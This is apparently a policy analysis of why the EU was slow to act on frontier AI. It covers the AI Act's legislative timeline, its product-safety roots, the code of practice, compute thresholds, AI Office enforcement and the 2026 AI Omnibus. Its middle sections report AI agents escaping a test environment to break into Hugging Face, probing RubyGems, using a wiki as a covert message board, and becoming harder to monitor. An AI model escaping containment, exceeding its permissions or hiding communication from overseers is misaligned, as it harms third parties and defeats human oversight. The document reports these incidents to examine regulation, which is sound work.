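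Of the 22 respondents in the first round, 18 thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years and leave gaps in regulation. Nearly all of them considered that undesirable. They disagreed on whether the Act's risk-based approach would be future-proof. One respondent called the idea that regulation always lags behind innovation an old argument that is not universally true. The same respondent wrote that the purpose of regulation is to set out the values that new technologies have to respect.

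Another expert said that the Act had taken years to draft and that many people still saw it as rushed and premature. The legislative history supports both points. The rules for high-risk systems were under discussion from 2021, but lawmakers worked out most of the duties for general-purpose models in the year after ChatGPT's release.

In the second round, the researchers asked how important various features were for keeping the rules flexible. Of the 18 people who answered, 15 rated adequate resources for the AI Office and national authorities as important, compared with 14 for updates through delegated and implementing acts and only nine for regulatory sandboxes. The exact shares mean little because the panel was small, included hardly anyone from industry, and answered before most of the Act applied. Still, these experts saw more promise in using and updating the Act than in the features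 meant to make it future-proof from the start.

### How much procedure explains

The EU can legislate much faster than it did on the AI Act, which took 39 months. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, the Council agreed its position in March 2026, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament and the Council held their final votes in June. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That was eight months after the proposal and six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

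The EU passed a law even faster during the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2021 the Commission proposed a common certificate to show that a traveller had been vaccinated, had tested negative or had recovered. Parliament and the Council passed the law under the ordinary procedure, and it applied from 1 July, less than four months after the proposal. Buying vaccines didn't require a new round of lawmaking, and the Commission had its first contract in August 2020, two months after presenting a plan for joint purchases.

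After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, EU ministers took eight days to grant refugees temporary protection, including the right to live and work in the EU. They could act this quickly because a 2001 directive already gave them the power. This is an argument for legislating early on AI, since a government can act within days when it already has the legal authority.

Other lawmaking continued during the pandemic. The European Parliament adopted 176 laws between the 2019 elections and the end of 2021, 24 more than in the first half of the previous term.

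These fast laws were simpler than the AI Act. The Omnibus amended an existing law and had a hard deadline, while the Covid certificate was a temporary measure for a single purpose. A law that covers everything from hiring software to frontier models and creates a new supervisor would take longer even if everyone considered it urgent. The fast cases are therefore best read as a minimum. Even when the Commission, Parliament and most governments all want a result, the procedure takes roughly four to eight months. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models gain about 9 points in eight months. An average law, with less urgency behind it, takes 17 months, in which time the models gain about 20 points.

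Political will can reduce the pacing problem but not remove it. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a problem for governments in general, so the problem alone cannot explain why Europe would be slower than others.

It also explains less of Europe's record than the length of the AI Act's history suggests. The Commission gained the power to enforce rules on general-purpose models 41 months after the release of GPT-4. Those months break down as follows:

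9 months to reach a deal + 8 months of formal steps + 24 months of phasing in = 41 months

Procedure accounts for at most the first 17 months, and lawmakers spent some of those disagreeing about what the law should say. They chose the other 24 months, which EU procedure did not require, although companies needed time to adapt and the AI Office had to hire staff. Late standards don't explain the two-year wait, because they delayed the rules for high-risk systems (by 16 months for uses such as hiring), while the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025.

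The length of the legislative process explains almost none of Europe's slow progress on awareness and model access. A member state could have set up a team to test frontier models at any time, without waiting for EU legislation. The heads of government could have held their Dublin discussion years earlier by putting it on the agenda.

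## A law built around products and uses

Another explanation concerns the kind of law that Parliament and the Council wrote, not how long they took to write it. The AI Act grew out of EU product-safety law, which works best for products with a known purpose and whose main checks happen when a product reaches the market. Frontier models have no fixed purpose, and they can do harm while their developers are still testing them. On this view, Europe's officials and standards bodies spent years preparing to check hiring software and medical devices, while the most serious new risks came from a few AI laboratories.

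The argument became stronger in the second half of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

### How product-safety law works

EU product-safety law covers goods from toys to lifts and medical devices, and most of it sets out the same steps. The manufacturer decides what the product is for, works out how it could hurt people, and designs it to meet the law's essential requirements. It then carries out a conformity assessment, or pays an independent body to do so for some riskier products, and puts the CE mark on the product. Once the product is on sale, national inspectors can test it and have it withdrawn or recalled.

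The AI Act uses terms from these laws. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. "Placing on the market" means first making a system or model available on the EU market. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use in the EU, including for the provider's own use. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski, 2026) describes the Act as modelled on Europe's product-safety regime and aimed at predictive AI systems.

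The approach suits many AI systems. Software that looks for tumours in lung scans has one job, so testers can run it on scans where doctors already know the diagnosis and count the mistakes. The hospital knows which company is responsible, and inspectors can order a recall if the software misses too many tumours. Testers can run similar checks on a tool that ranks job applicants, for instance to see whether it scores equally qualified men and women differently. These checks stay useful however powerful frontier models become.

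They work much less well for a model that can write code, answer medical questions and operate a computer. Nobody can list all its uses, so no test can produce an error rate for "its purpose". Checking one tool built on the model also reveals little about the next tool.

Product-safety law is less rigid than the argument suggests. Inspectors keep their powers after a product goes on sale, manufacturers must consider foreseeable conditions of use, and some rules apply to equipment that a company builds for its own use. But the law mostly excludes prototypes. That made sense for lifts, because a prototype in a workshop mainly endangers the workers there, and workplace safety law protects them. An AI model that reaches the internet during a test, however, can damage the systems of strangers in another country.

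Developers also have their best models for some time before anyone else does. The legal commentary *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, updated 2026) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. It also cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

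### The model rules and the code of practice

The later rules for general-purpose models depart from the product-safety framework. They apply to the model itself, which largely solves the problem of relying on a system's intended purpose. But lawmakers kept product law's starting point, so under Article 2 the Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market.

The code of practice turns the general duties into more specific commitments. Thirteen independent experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted it between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers, rights holders and civil society groups. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for providers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs the safety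 chapter agrees to

1. write a framework that explains how it will judge systemic risks and which levels of risk it considers acceptable
2. look for such risks in each model, always including cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control
3. evaluate the model, and go on with its development, release or use only if the risks are acceptable
4. send the AI Office a report on the model, including how the company uses it to develop or oversee other models
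5. keep track of serious incidents and report them.

Several of these commitments apply long before a model goes on sale. As Pistillo points out, signatories promise to assess risks across a model's "entire" lifecycle, and the code treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

The code also covers "near misses", a term that does not appear in the Act. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), signatories must reassess their whole framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. To make companies less reluctant to report incidents, the code states that doing so is not an admission of wrongdoing.

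Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole code in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Each signatory decides what level of risk it will accept and does most of the testing itself, so the code is worth little unless the AI Office checks the work.

### Computation that the threshold misses

The Act's training threshold of 10^25 operations leaves out the extra computation that reasoning models use when they answer. An example with invented but realistic numbers shows how large that extra computation can be.

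A rule of thumb among AI researchers puts training at about six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations

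The model is below the threshold. A short answer of 500 tokens, and a long one in which the model works through a problem over 50,000 tokens, then cost:

2 × 10^11 × 500 = 10^14 operations

2 × 10^11 × 50,000 = 10^16 operations

The long answer takes a hundred times as much computation and is often much better on hard problems in mathematics or programming. A user can also run the model many times and keep the best result. Neither changes the training total of 6 × 10^24, so the presumption of systemic risk still does not apply.

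The gap is narrower than this example may suggest. Under the Act's preamble, the total includes later training that improves a model before release, such as training it to reason. The largest developers' frontier models generally exceed the threshold anyway, and they stay in the systemic-risk class however people run them. The danger is that a provider tests them with short answers and underestimates what they can do with more time.

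The threshold is more likely to miss smaller models that reason well. The Commission can designate these models one by one, but it first has to find out what they can do. The threshold is therefore a poor way to notice new capabilities. It doesn't explain a slow response to OpenAI or Anthropic, though, because both signed the chapter for providers of models with systemic risk.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

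In July 2026, OpenAI models left the company's test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The first question under the AI Act is whether the models were on the EU market, and at least one of them probably was. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), lists GPT-5.6 Sol among them. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 earlier that month, and DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* describes GPT-5.6 Sol as a released product available in Europe. OpenAI could still argue that the version in the test was not the one it sold.

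Unreleased models took part too, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026), and their status is harder to determine. Pistillo sets out two routes by which the Act might cover a model that a company uses only internally:

- The Commission's guidelines give a model's use in "internal processes" as an example of placing it on the market.
- Under the preamble, a model counts as being on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system of its own and puts that system into service. Pistillo finds this route more persuasive, because companies usually give their internal models tools and permissions, which turns them into systems.

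There are also good arguments that the Act does not cover internal use. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act also covers "putting into service" for a company's own use only if it happens in the EU, and it is unclear what that means for a model that runs on computers in the United States. Pistillo himself calls the question open. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would assess each incident separately.

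Even if the market condition is met, Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. As worded, the exemption should not cover a test of a model that OpenAI had already released, but it might cover a test of an unreleased one. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that this phrase refers to temporary trials outside the laboratory with human participants and official approval, a description that hardly fits an accidental escape.

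Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, reads the exemption broadly. He told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service by its developer. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports Scannell's and the official's comments and adds that the break-in affected Hugging Face customers in the EU.

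Risto Uuk, head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, agrees with the Commission. He told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that starts operating in the real world. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said the Commission's case-by-case approach does not provide enough legal certainty, and wants it to explain how it interprets the exemption. He said the Act needs an update if the exemption covers escapes.

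The Commission's reading makes practical sense, since a company should not escape supervision because its containment failed. The Act's text supports that reading less clearly. The rules for general-purpose models depend on whether the provider has placed the model on the market, not on whether the model has harmed a European customer. The Act does cover AI systems outside the EU when people use their output there, but a break-in is hard to describe as "use". Until a court rules, the Commission has a strong case on GPT-5.6 Sol and an uncertain one on the unreleased models.

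### What companies must report and what the AI Office can demand

If the Act applies, OpenAI had all the duties of a provider of models with systemic risk. The Commission told Soares that the duty to manage risks lasts from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. That is hard to reconcile with the official's assurance that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing. The two statements are consistent only if the Commission waits until a model reaches the market, or escapes, and then examines what the company did earlier.

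The Act's narrow definition of a serious incident also weakens the duty to report incidents. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The code is more specific about hacking and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

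OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this report, but that future incidents may not meet the test for mandatory reporting.

Two other OpenAI incidents show how much discretion companies have. In May 2026, the company's agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, as independent researchers revealed in September. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no formal report. The company said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had looked for security flaws to exploit.

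In the other incident, OpenAI agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. Hennis doubts that this met the Act's definition of a serious incident, because nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. He writes that the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had reported it anyway, but Euractiv wrote eleven days later that the company had not. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September, along with a new internal process for reporting them. The AI Office learned about much of this at the same time as the public, or shortly before.

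The table lists the AI Office's powers to follow up on an incident. The list comes from Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), a German article on the Commission's dispute with the AI companies.

| Article of the Act | Power over providers of general-purpose models | Reported use by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Since 24 August |
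| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None, but the Commission raised it publicly in September |
| 101 | Impose fines, including for misleading answers and refused access | None |

Before acting under Article 93, the Commission usually holds a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

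Under Article 93, the AI Office can ask a provider to restrict or recall a model. This contradicts Scannell's claim to MLex that the Office cannot restrict models on the European market. His claim that fines are its strongest power is more accurate, because the Office relies on the threat of a fine if the provider refuses.

A recall would also do little about an unreleased model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He would rather see regulators spell out which safeguards they can require, perhaps including limits on a model's internet access until the company has solved its safety problems.

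The AI Office is also limited in the Hugging Face case because the break-in happened before its powers began on 2 August. It can ask about the break-in now, but a fine for conduct before that date would invite a legal challenge.

### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, just over three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

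Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that week that this was the first use of the new powers but did not name the companies. More than 30 providers received requests. The questions covered safety, security, copyright and transparency. According to Cornelißen, most requests went to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, and in mid-September it was still unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

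On 11 September, after questions about OpenAI's agents, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their house in order. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites the same report, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the questions covered external evaluation, the monitoring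 of how people use the models, and security, including whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

In November, the Commission went back to both companies to ask how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The answers could fill gaps in what officials know. But three months after the first requests, the Commission was still asking questions, and no one had reported an inspection of a model under Article 92.

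### The rules or their use?

Many people who know the Act well think its model rules are broad enough and that the problem is using them. A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, agrees that the legal powers exist, but told Soares that the AI Office needs political backing, money and technical expertise to use them immediately.

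Three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, make a similar case in an open letter to the European Council, with support from two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Uuk reports that they want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, removal from the market and fines. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

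This reply is convincing for most frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make money by selling access to their models, so the models they test usually reach the European market soon. The Commission can then ask how the company handled risks during development, and the companies that signed the code have promised to manage those risks from the beginning.

The case for regulating AI through product law is weaker for a model that a company never sells, such as one it keeps to speed up its own research. Such a model could be more capable than anything on the market, and the AI Office might have no clear right to ask about it. California's SB 53 avoids this problem because it applies whether or not a model is for sale. As Pistillo notes, it requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their frontier models. The AI Act has no equally clear provision,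 probably partly because it grew out of product law.

Injured parties could also go to court, but the law there also focused on products. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that under the EU's Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He suggested that the question with AI is whether that defence should be enough, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent the escape. A proposed directive on AI liability might have dealt with such cases, but the Commission withdrew it.

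The claim that Europe's effort went to the wrong place is only partly right. High-risk systems take up most of the Act, and standards bodies have spent years on rules that still don't apply. But private committees and national experts did most of that work, and the AI Office still had the code for frontier models ready before the duties began. Product-safety law also didn't require legislators to delay the Commission's power to enforce those duties until August 2026. Without that delay, the AI Office could have asked OpenAI, before its models broke into Hugging Face, how it contained them.

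## Industrial competition and the loosening of AI rules

When lawmakers decided that the Commission would have to wait until August 2026 to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, they were also worried about European companies. A common explanation for Europe's caution starts from that worry:

1. European leaders believe that Europe is losing to the United States and China in AI.
2. They believe that regulation is one of the causes.
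3. They therefore resist new duties on frontier models and relax the rules they already have.

This explanation is about what leaders believe, so it could be right even if regulation does European companies little harm. Leaders' statements and actions from 2023 to 2026 show whether they held these beliefs and acted on them. Whether loosening the rules was a good idea depends on whether the beliefs are true.

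### The 2023 dispute over binding rules for models

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on the developers of "foundation models", the usual term then for large general-purpose models. European companies were already organising against the idea. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, helped start an open letter in which 150 companies warned that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. He had called for more regulation as a minister, but by 2023 he was a co-founder and the main lobbyist of Mistral, a French AI start-up.

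Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) describes the access that small AI companies had to senior officials. Mistral had 22 employees, and its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department a little over two months after its founding. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers, state secretaries and Chancellor Olaf Scholz between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, was a guest at the cabinet's summer retreat.

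Both companies wanted the law to regulate what people do with AI rather than the models themselves. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, compared models to the programming language C (quoted in Willison, 2023). People can write malware in C, he argued, but governments ban the malware and not the language. The comparison was already debatable in 2023, because someone who uses C has to know how to write the malware, while a capable model can write it for them. It looks even weaker now that OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face during a test.

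The French and German governments sided with the companies, and Italy joined them. France and Germany argued that home-grown companies such as Mistral would suffer, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. On 9 November 2023, Parliament's representatives walked out of a meeting on the AI Act two hours early because of opposition to any regulation of foundation models, Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* reports. The IAPP article quotes Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, as saying that when he left the room he would have put the law's chances at 10% at most.

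The three governments then proposed "mandatory self-regulation" as an alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a "non-paper", or informal document for negotiators. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a short description of a model's abilities, limits and testing. The governments also opposed stricter rules for the largest models. According to The Decoder, they feared that if the rules bound only the big, mostly American developers, customers would trust smaller European ones less.

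Parliament refused, and one of its officials told Euractiv (2023) that the non-paper was "a declaration of war". *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) reported Voss as saying that even minimum standards would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other companies. But Parliament could not ignore the non-paper. France, Germany and Italy have almost half of the EU's population, so they needed only one more government to block the law in the Council. Time was also short, with European elections due in June 2024.

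The table compares what the three governments asked for with what they got.

| Issue | Non-paper, November 2023 | AI Act, as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the rules | Codes of conduct | Binding duties, with a voluntary code of practice |
| Stricter rules for the most capable models | No | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| Documentation | A model card for each model | Technical documentation, and information for companies that build on the model |
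| Sanctions | None at first, perhaps later after repeated breaches | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, from August 2026 |

They lost on the two main points, since the duties are binding and stricter for the most capable models, but they did better on the content. Corporate Europe Observatory points out that the final deal left out most of what Parliament had wanted, such as checks on fundamental rights. The model duties also applied without sanctions for the first year, though the non-paper may not have been the reason.

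Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, concludes that Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the large American companies captured the process. "Captured" is too strong, because the deal imposed the binding rules they had fought. Still, Mistral's Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's Andrulis said it was fine. One reason may be that the two-tier system, which their governments had opposed, spared the European companies the stricter duties. According to the group, GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold for those duties at the time.

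In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying to soften the AI Act. That damaged the claim that lighter rules would protect Europe's technological independence, although the overlap doesn't show that the French government knew about the talks.

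President Emmanuel Macron attacked the deal on the AI Act on 11 December 2023, the Monday after negotiators reached it. He said Europe was very far behind the Chinese and the Americans and risked regulating things it no longer produced or invented, and he complained that Britain would not have the same rules (Brussels Signal, *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says*, 2023). His speech leaves little doubt that at least one of Europe's most powerful leaders held both beliefs in the argument. France still voted for the Act a few weeks later.

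### The Draghi report

In September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force, the worry about competitiveness became official policy. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, published a report on the EU's competitiveness that von der Leyen had requested. He found that technology explained most of the difference in productivity growth between the EU and the United States. Truth on the Market's *Draghi Report Highlights Why to Be Wary of the ‘Brussels Effect’* (2024) notes that the difference shrinks to 0.2 percentage points when the technology sector is excluded.

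Draghi gave regulation part of the blame. He counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and over 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states (quoted in Collison, *Draghi on Europe*). He objected to laws that set rules in advance for how companies must behave to prevent possible harm, citing the AI Act's extra duties for models above a computation threshold. At an event that month, he said "We are killing our companies" about Europe's privacy and AI laws (ANSA, 2024).

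The report itself is more balanced. It praises the ambitions of the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, but criticises their complexity and the risk that they overlap or contradict each other, according to heise online's *Draghi competition report*. It also recommends better computing infrastructure, faster networks and a stronger electronics industry (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). These cost far more public money than simplifying a law.

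EU leaders adopted Draghi's diagnosis quickly. In October 2024 the European Council asked all EU institutions to act on his report as a priority, and in November the leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in their Budapest declaration. In January 2025 the Commission presented its "competitiveness compass", a plan for economic growth. The Commission says in *High-level conference on competitiveness* that Draghi directly inspired 90% of the plan's main initiatives.

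By the end of 2024, the heads of all 27 EU governments had endorsed the view that Europe had too many rules. Their joint endorsement is better evidence of what leaders believed than any single speech. However, they were thinking of regulation in general, including farming, chemicals and company reporting, and did not single out the duties for frontier models.

### Liability and calls to "stop the clock"

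In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI liability directive to help people harmed by AI systems sue for damages. Victims often can't prove what went wrong inside such a system. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and the Council. That reason is plausible, as the proposal had moved slowly for more than two years. But the announcement came two weeks after the competitiveness compass, and in the same month the Commission withdrew a proposal on patents that Parliament had already approved. The US government was also pressing Europe to regulate technology companies less. The withdrawal is consistent with the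 argument about industrial competition but does not prove it. It removed a possible new duty and left the AI Act unchanged.

In June 2025 dozens of start-ups and investors published an open letter about the AI Act. In July a group of larger companies, including Lufthansa, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the duties for general-purpose models, due that August, and the high-risk rules, due a year later. According to Sifted, the larger companies argued that unclear and overlapping rules would hold back European AI champions and stop other industries from using AI at the scale that global competition requires.

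The Commission kept to the date for applying the rules on general-purpose models. In a September 2025 speech (*Mario Draghi in Brussels*, 2025), Draghi asked for a pause only on the high-risk rules, "until we better understand the drawbacks". He said that the first prohibitions had caused no major complications, and that the code of practice and the Commission's guidelines had clarified responsibilities.

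In the same speech, Draghi complained that Europe was too slow and said it was complacent to blame the EU's structure. He wanted faster investment and slower regulation, so the two demands are compatible. He also wanted enforcement after the fact, based on a model's capabilities and "demonstrated risks". That may be reasonable for hiring software, because an official can compare its decisions with those of human recruiters. But if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, waiting for a demonstrated risk could mean waiting for an attack, unless tests before release count as a demonstration.

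### The AI Omnibus

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus two months after Draghi's speech, on 19 November 2025. By the time it entered into force on 27 July 2026, Parliament and the Council had agreed on these dates:

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
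| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The postponement can permanently exempt some AI systems. The law firm Orrick explains in *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that the rules for listed uses will cover a system already on the market in December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards or if public authorities use it. A company that sells hiring software in 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged may therefore never have to meet the rules.

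The Omnibus also relaxed some rules permanently. AI in machinery now falls mainly under the EU's machinery law, and companies with fewer than 750 employees can use simpler paperwork if they also stay below certain financial limits. Parliament and the Council rejected some of the Commission's other proposals. For example, according to the law firm Cooley, providers who decide that their system is exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it in an EU database, though the procedure is simpler.

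Other parts made the Act stricter. The new ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can now carry out inspections and impose repeated penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that keeps breaking the rules, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

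Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, but 174 members abstained, compared with 49 in the vote on the original Act.

The Commission gave mainly practical reasons for the Omnibus. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) cited late standards and governments that had not yet named the authorities and testing bodies the Act requires. The Commission had received 718 responses to its first round of consultations and 513 to a later one, and said most supported simpler rules. It estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million. It published no full impact assessment because, it said, the changes were technical and left no real policy options to compare.

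When the Council adopted the law, it presented the same changes as part of the EU's competition with other economies. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister who spoke for the Council, called the law a "decisive step towards a more competitive European Union". The Council's press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, quotes her and traces the law back to EU leaders' endorsement of the Draghi report in October 2024.

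CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the proposed delay to the AI Act but complained that the Commission had not raised the computation threshold for systemic risk. Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, criticised the proposal as deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, warned that a biased AI model could cause someone to be denied a loan without knowing the model was responsible. Armangau reported all three reactions in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*.

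The practical reasons for more time were real, but many governments had helped create the problem by missing the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, and then voted for more time because of it. Late standards also can't explain the permanent changes, such as lighter paperwork for mid-sized companies. The wish to be more competitive is a better explanation for those changes.

BEUC's account does not fit the final law well. The largest American companies are most concerned about the rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers did not change those rules, and they gave the AI Office more power over the systems these companies build on their own models. Many of the companies that benefit from the delay to the high-risk rules are banks, recruiters and manufacturers, including European ones.

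So the third step of the argument is only half right. EU leaders relaxed old rules on AI systems, but the duties for frontier models survived the non-paper, the "stop the clock" letter and the Omnibus. Competition may still have slowed the response to frontier models indirectly. Bruegel's *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025) mentions that a government that uses political capital on an Omnibus may have less left for other measures. Brussels spent the eight months before August 2026 renegotiating rules on hiring software and machinery. It could have used that time to prepare new measures on frontier models, though it is hard to know whether it would have.

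### How much regulation holds Europe back

Leaders were clearly right about the first belief, that Europe is behind. Draghi said in 2025 that the United States had produced 40 large foundation models the year before, China 15 and the EU three. The evidence for the second belief is weaker.

The AI Act came too late to be a main cause. None of its rules applied before 2025, so it could have influenced the 2024 figures only by scaring off investors in advance. Some investors probably did hesitate, but American companies were already far ahead when the Commission proposed the law in 2021.

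The GDPR is a more likely cause, as it has applied since 2018 and AI developers need a lot of data. Draghi cited research that found it had raised the cost of data by about 20% for EU companies compared with American ones. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that privacy rules have cut small technology companies' profits by more than 15%. Bruegel does not dispute that privacy costs money, but argues that the expense results from the GDPR working as intended. The law requires companies to collect only the data they need, so they have less of it. A government can decide that the expense is too great, but it can't expect companies to use as much data as American ones do without weakening European privacy.

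The AI Act also binds American companies that sell in the EU, but its duties are harder for small companies to meet. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), an industry association, used Commission data to argue that a company with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to bring one AI product to market under the Act. That cost would be serious for a start-up but trivial for Google. However, DIGITALEUROPE was lobbying against the rules at the time, and the figure would not apply to the many AI products that the Act leaves almost unregulated.

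Lack of money is a larger problem. European AI start-ups raised $12.8 billion in 2024 and American ones $80.8 billion, according to Bruegel. Batista Cabanas and Heinz report in *AI power play* that American venture capital firms manage about six times as much money as European ones, and that only about 18% of European venture capital crosses a border within Europe. Clark Parsons, who leads the European Startup Network, wants the EU to stop thinking about how to regulate, but when he had to name one main hurdle for AI start-ups, he chose finance. His example was Lovable, a Swedish AI company registered in Delaware because capital is easier to get there.

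The savings from the Omnibus are small next to this gap:

$80.8 billion − $12.8 billion = $68 billion

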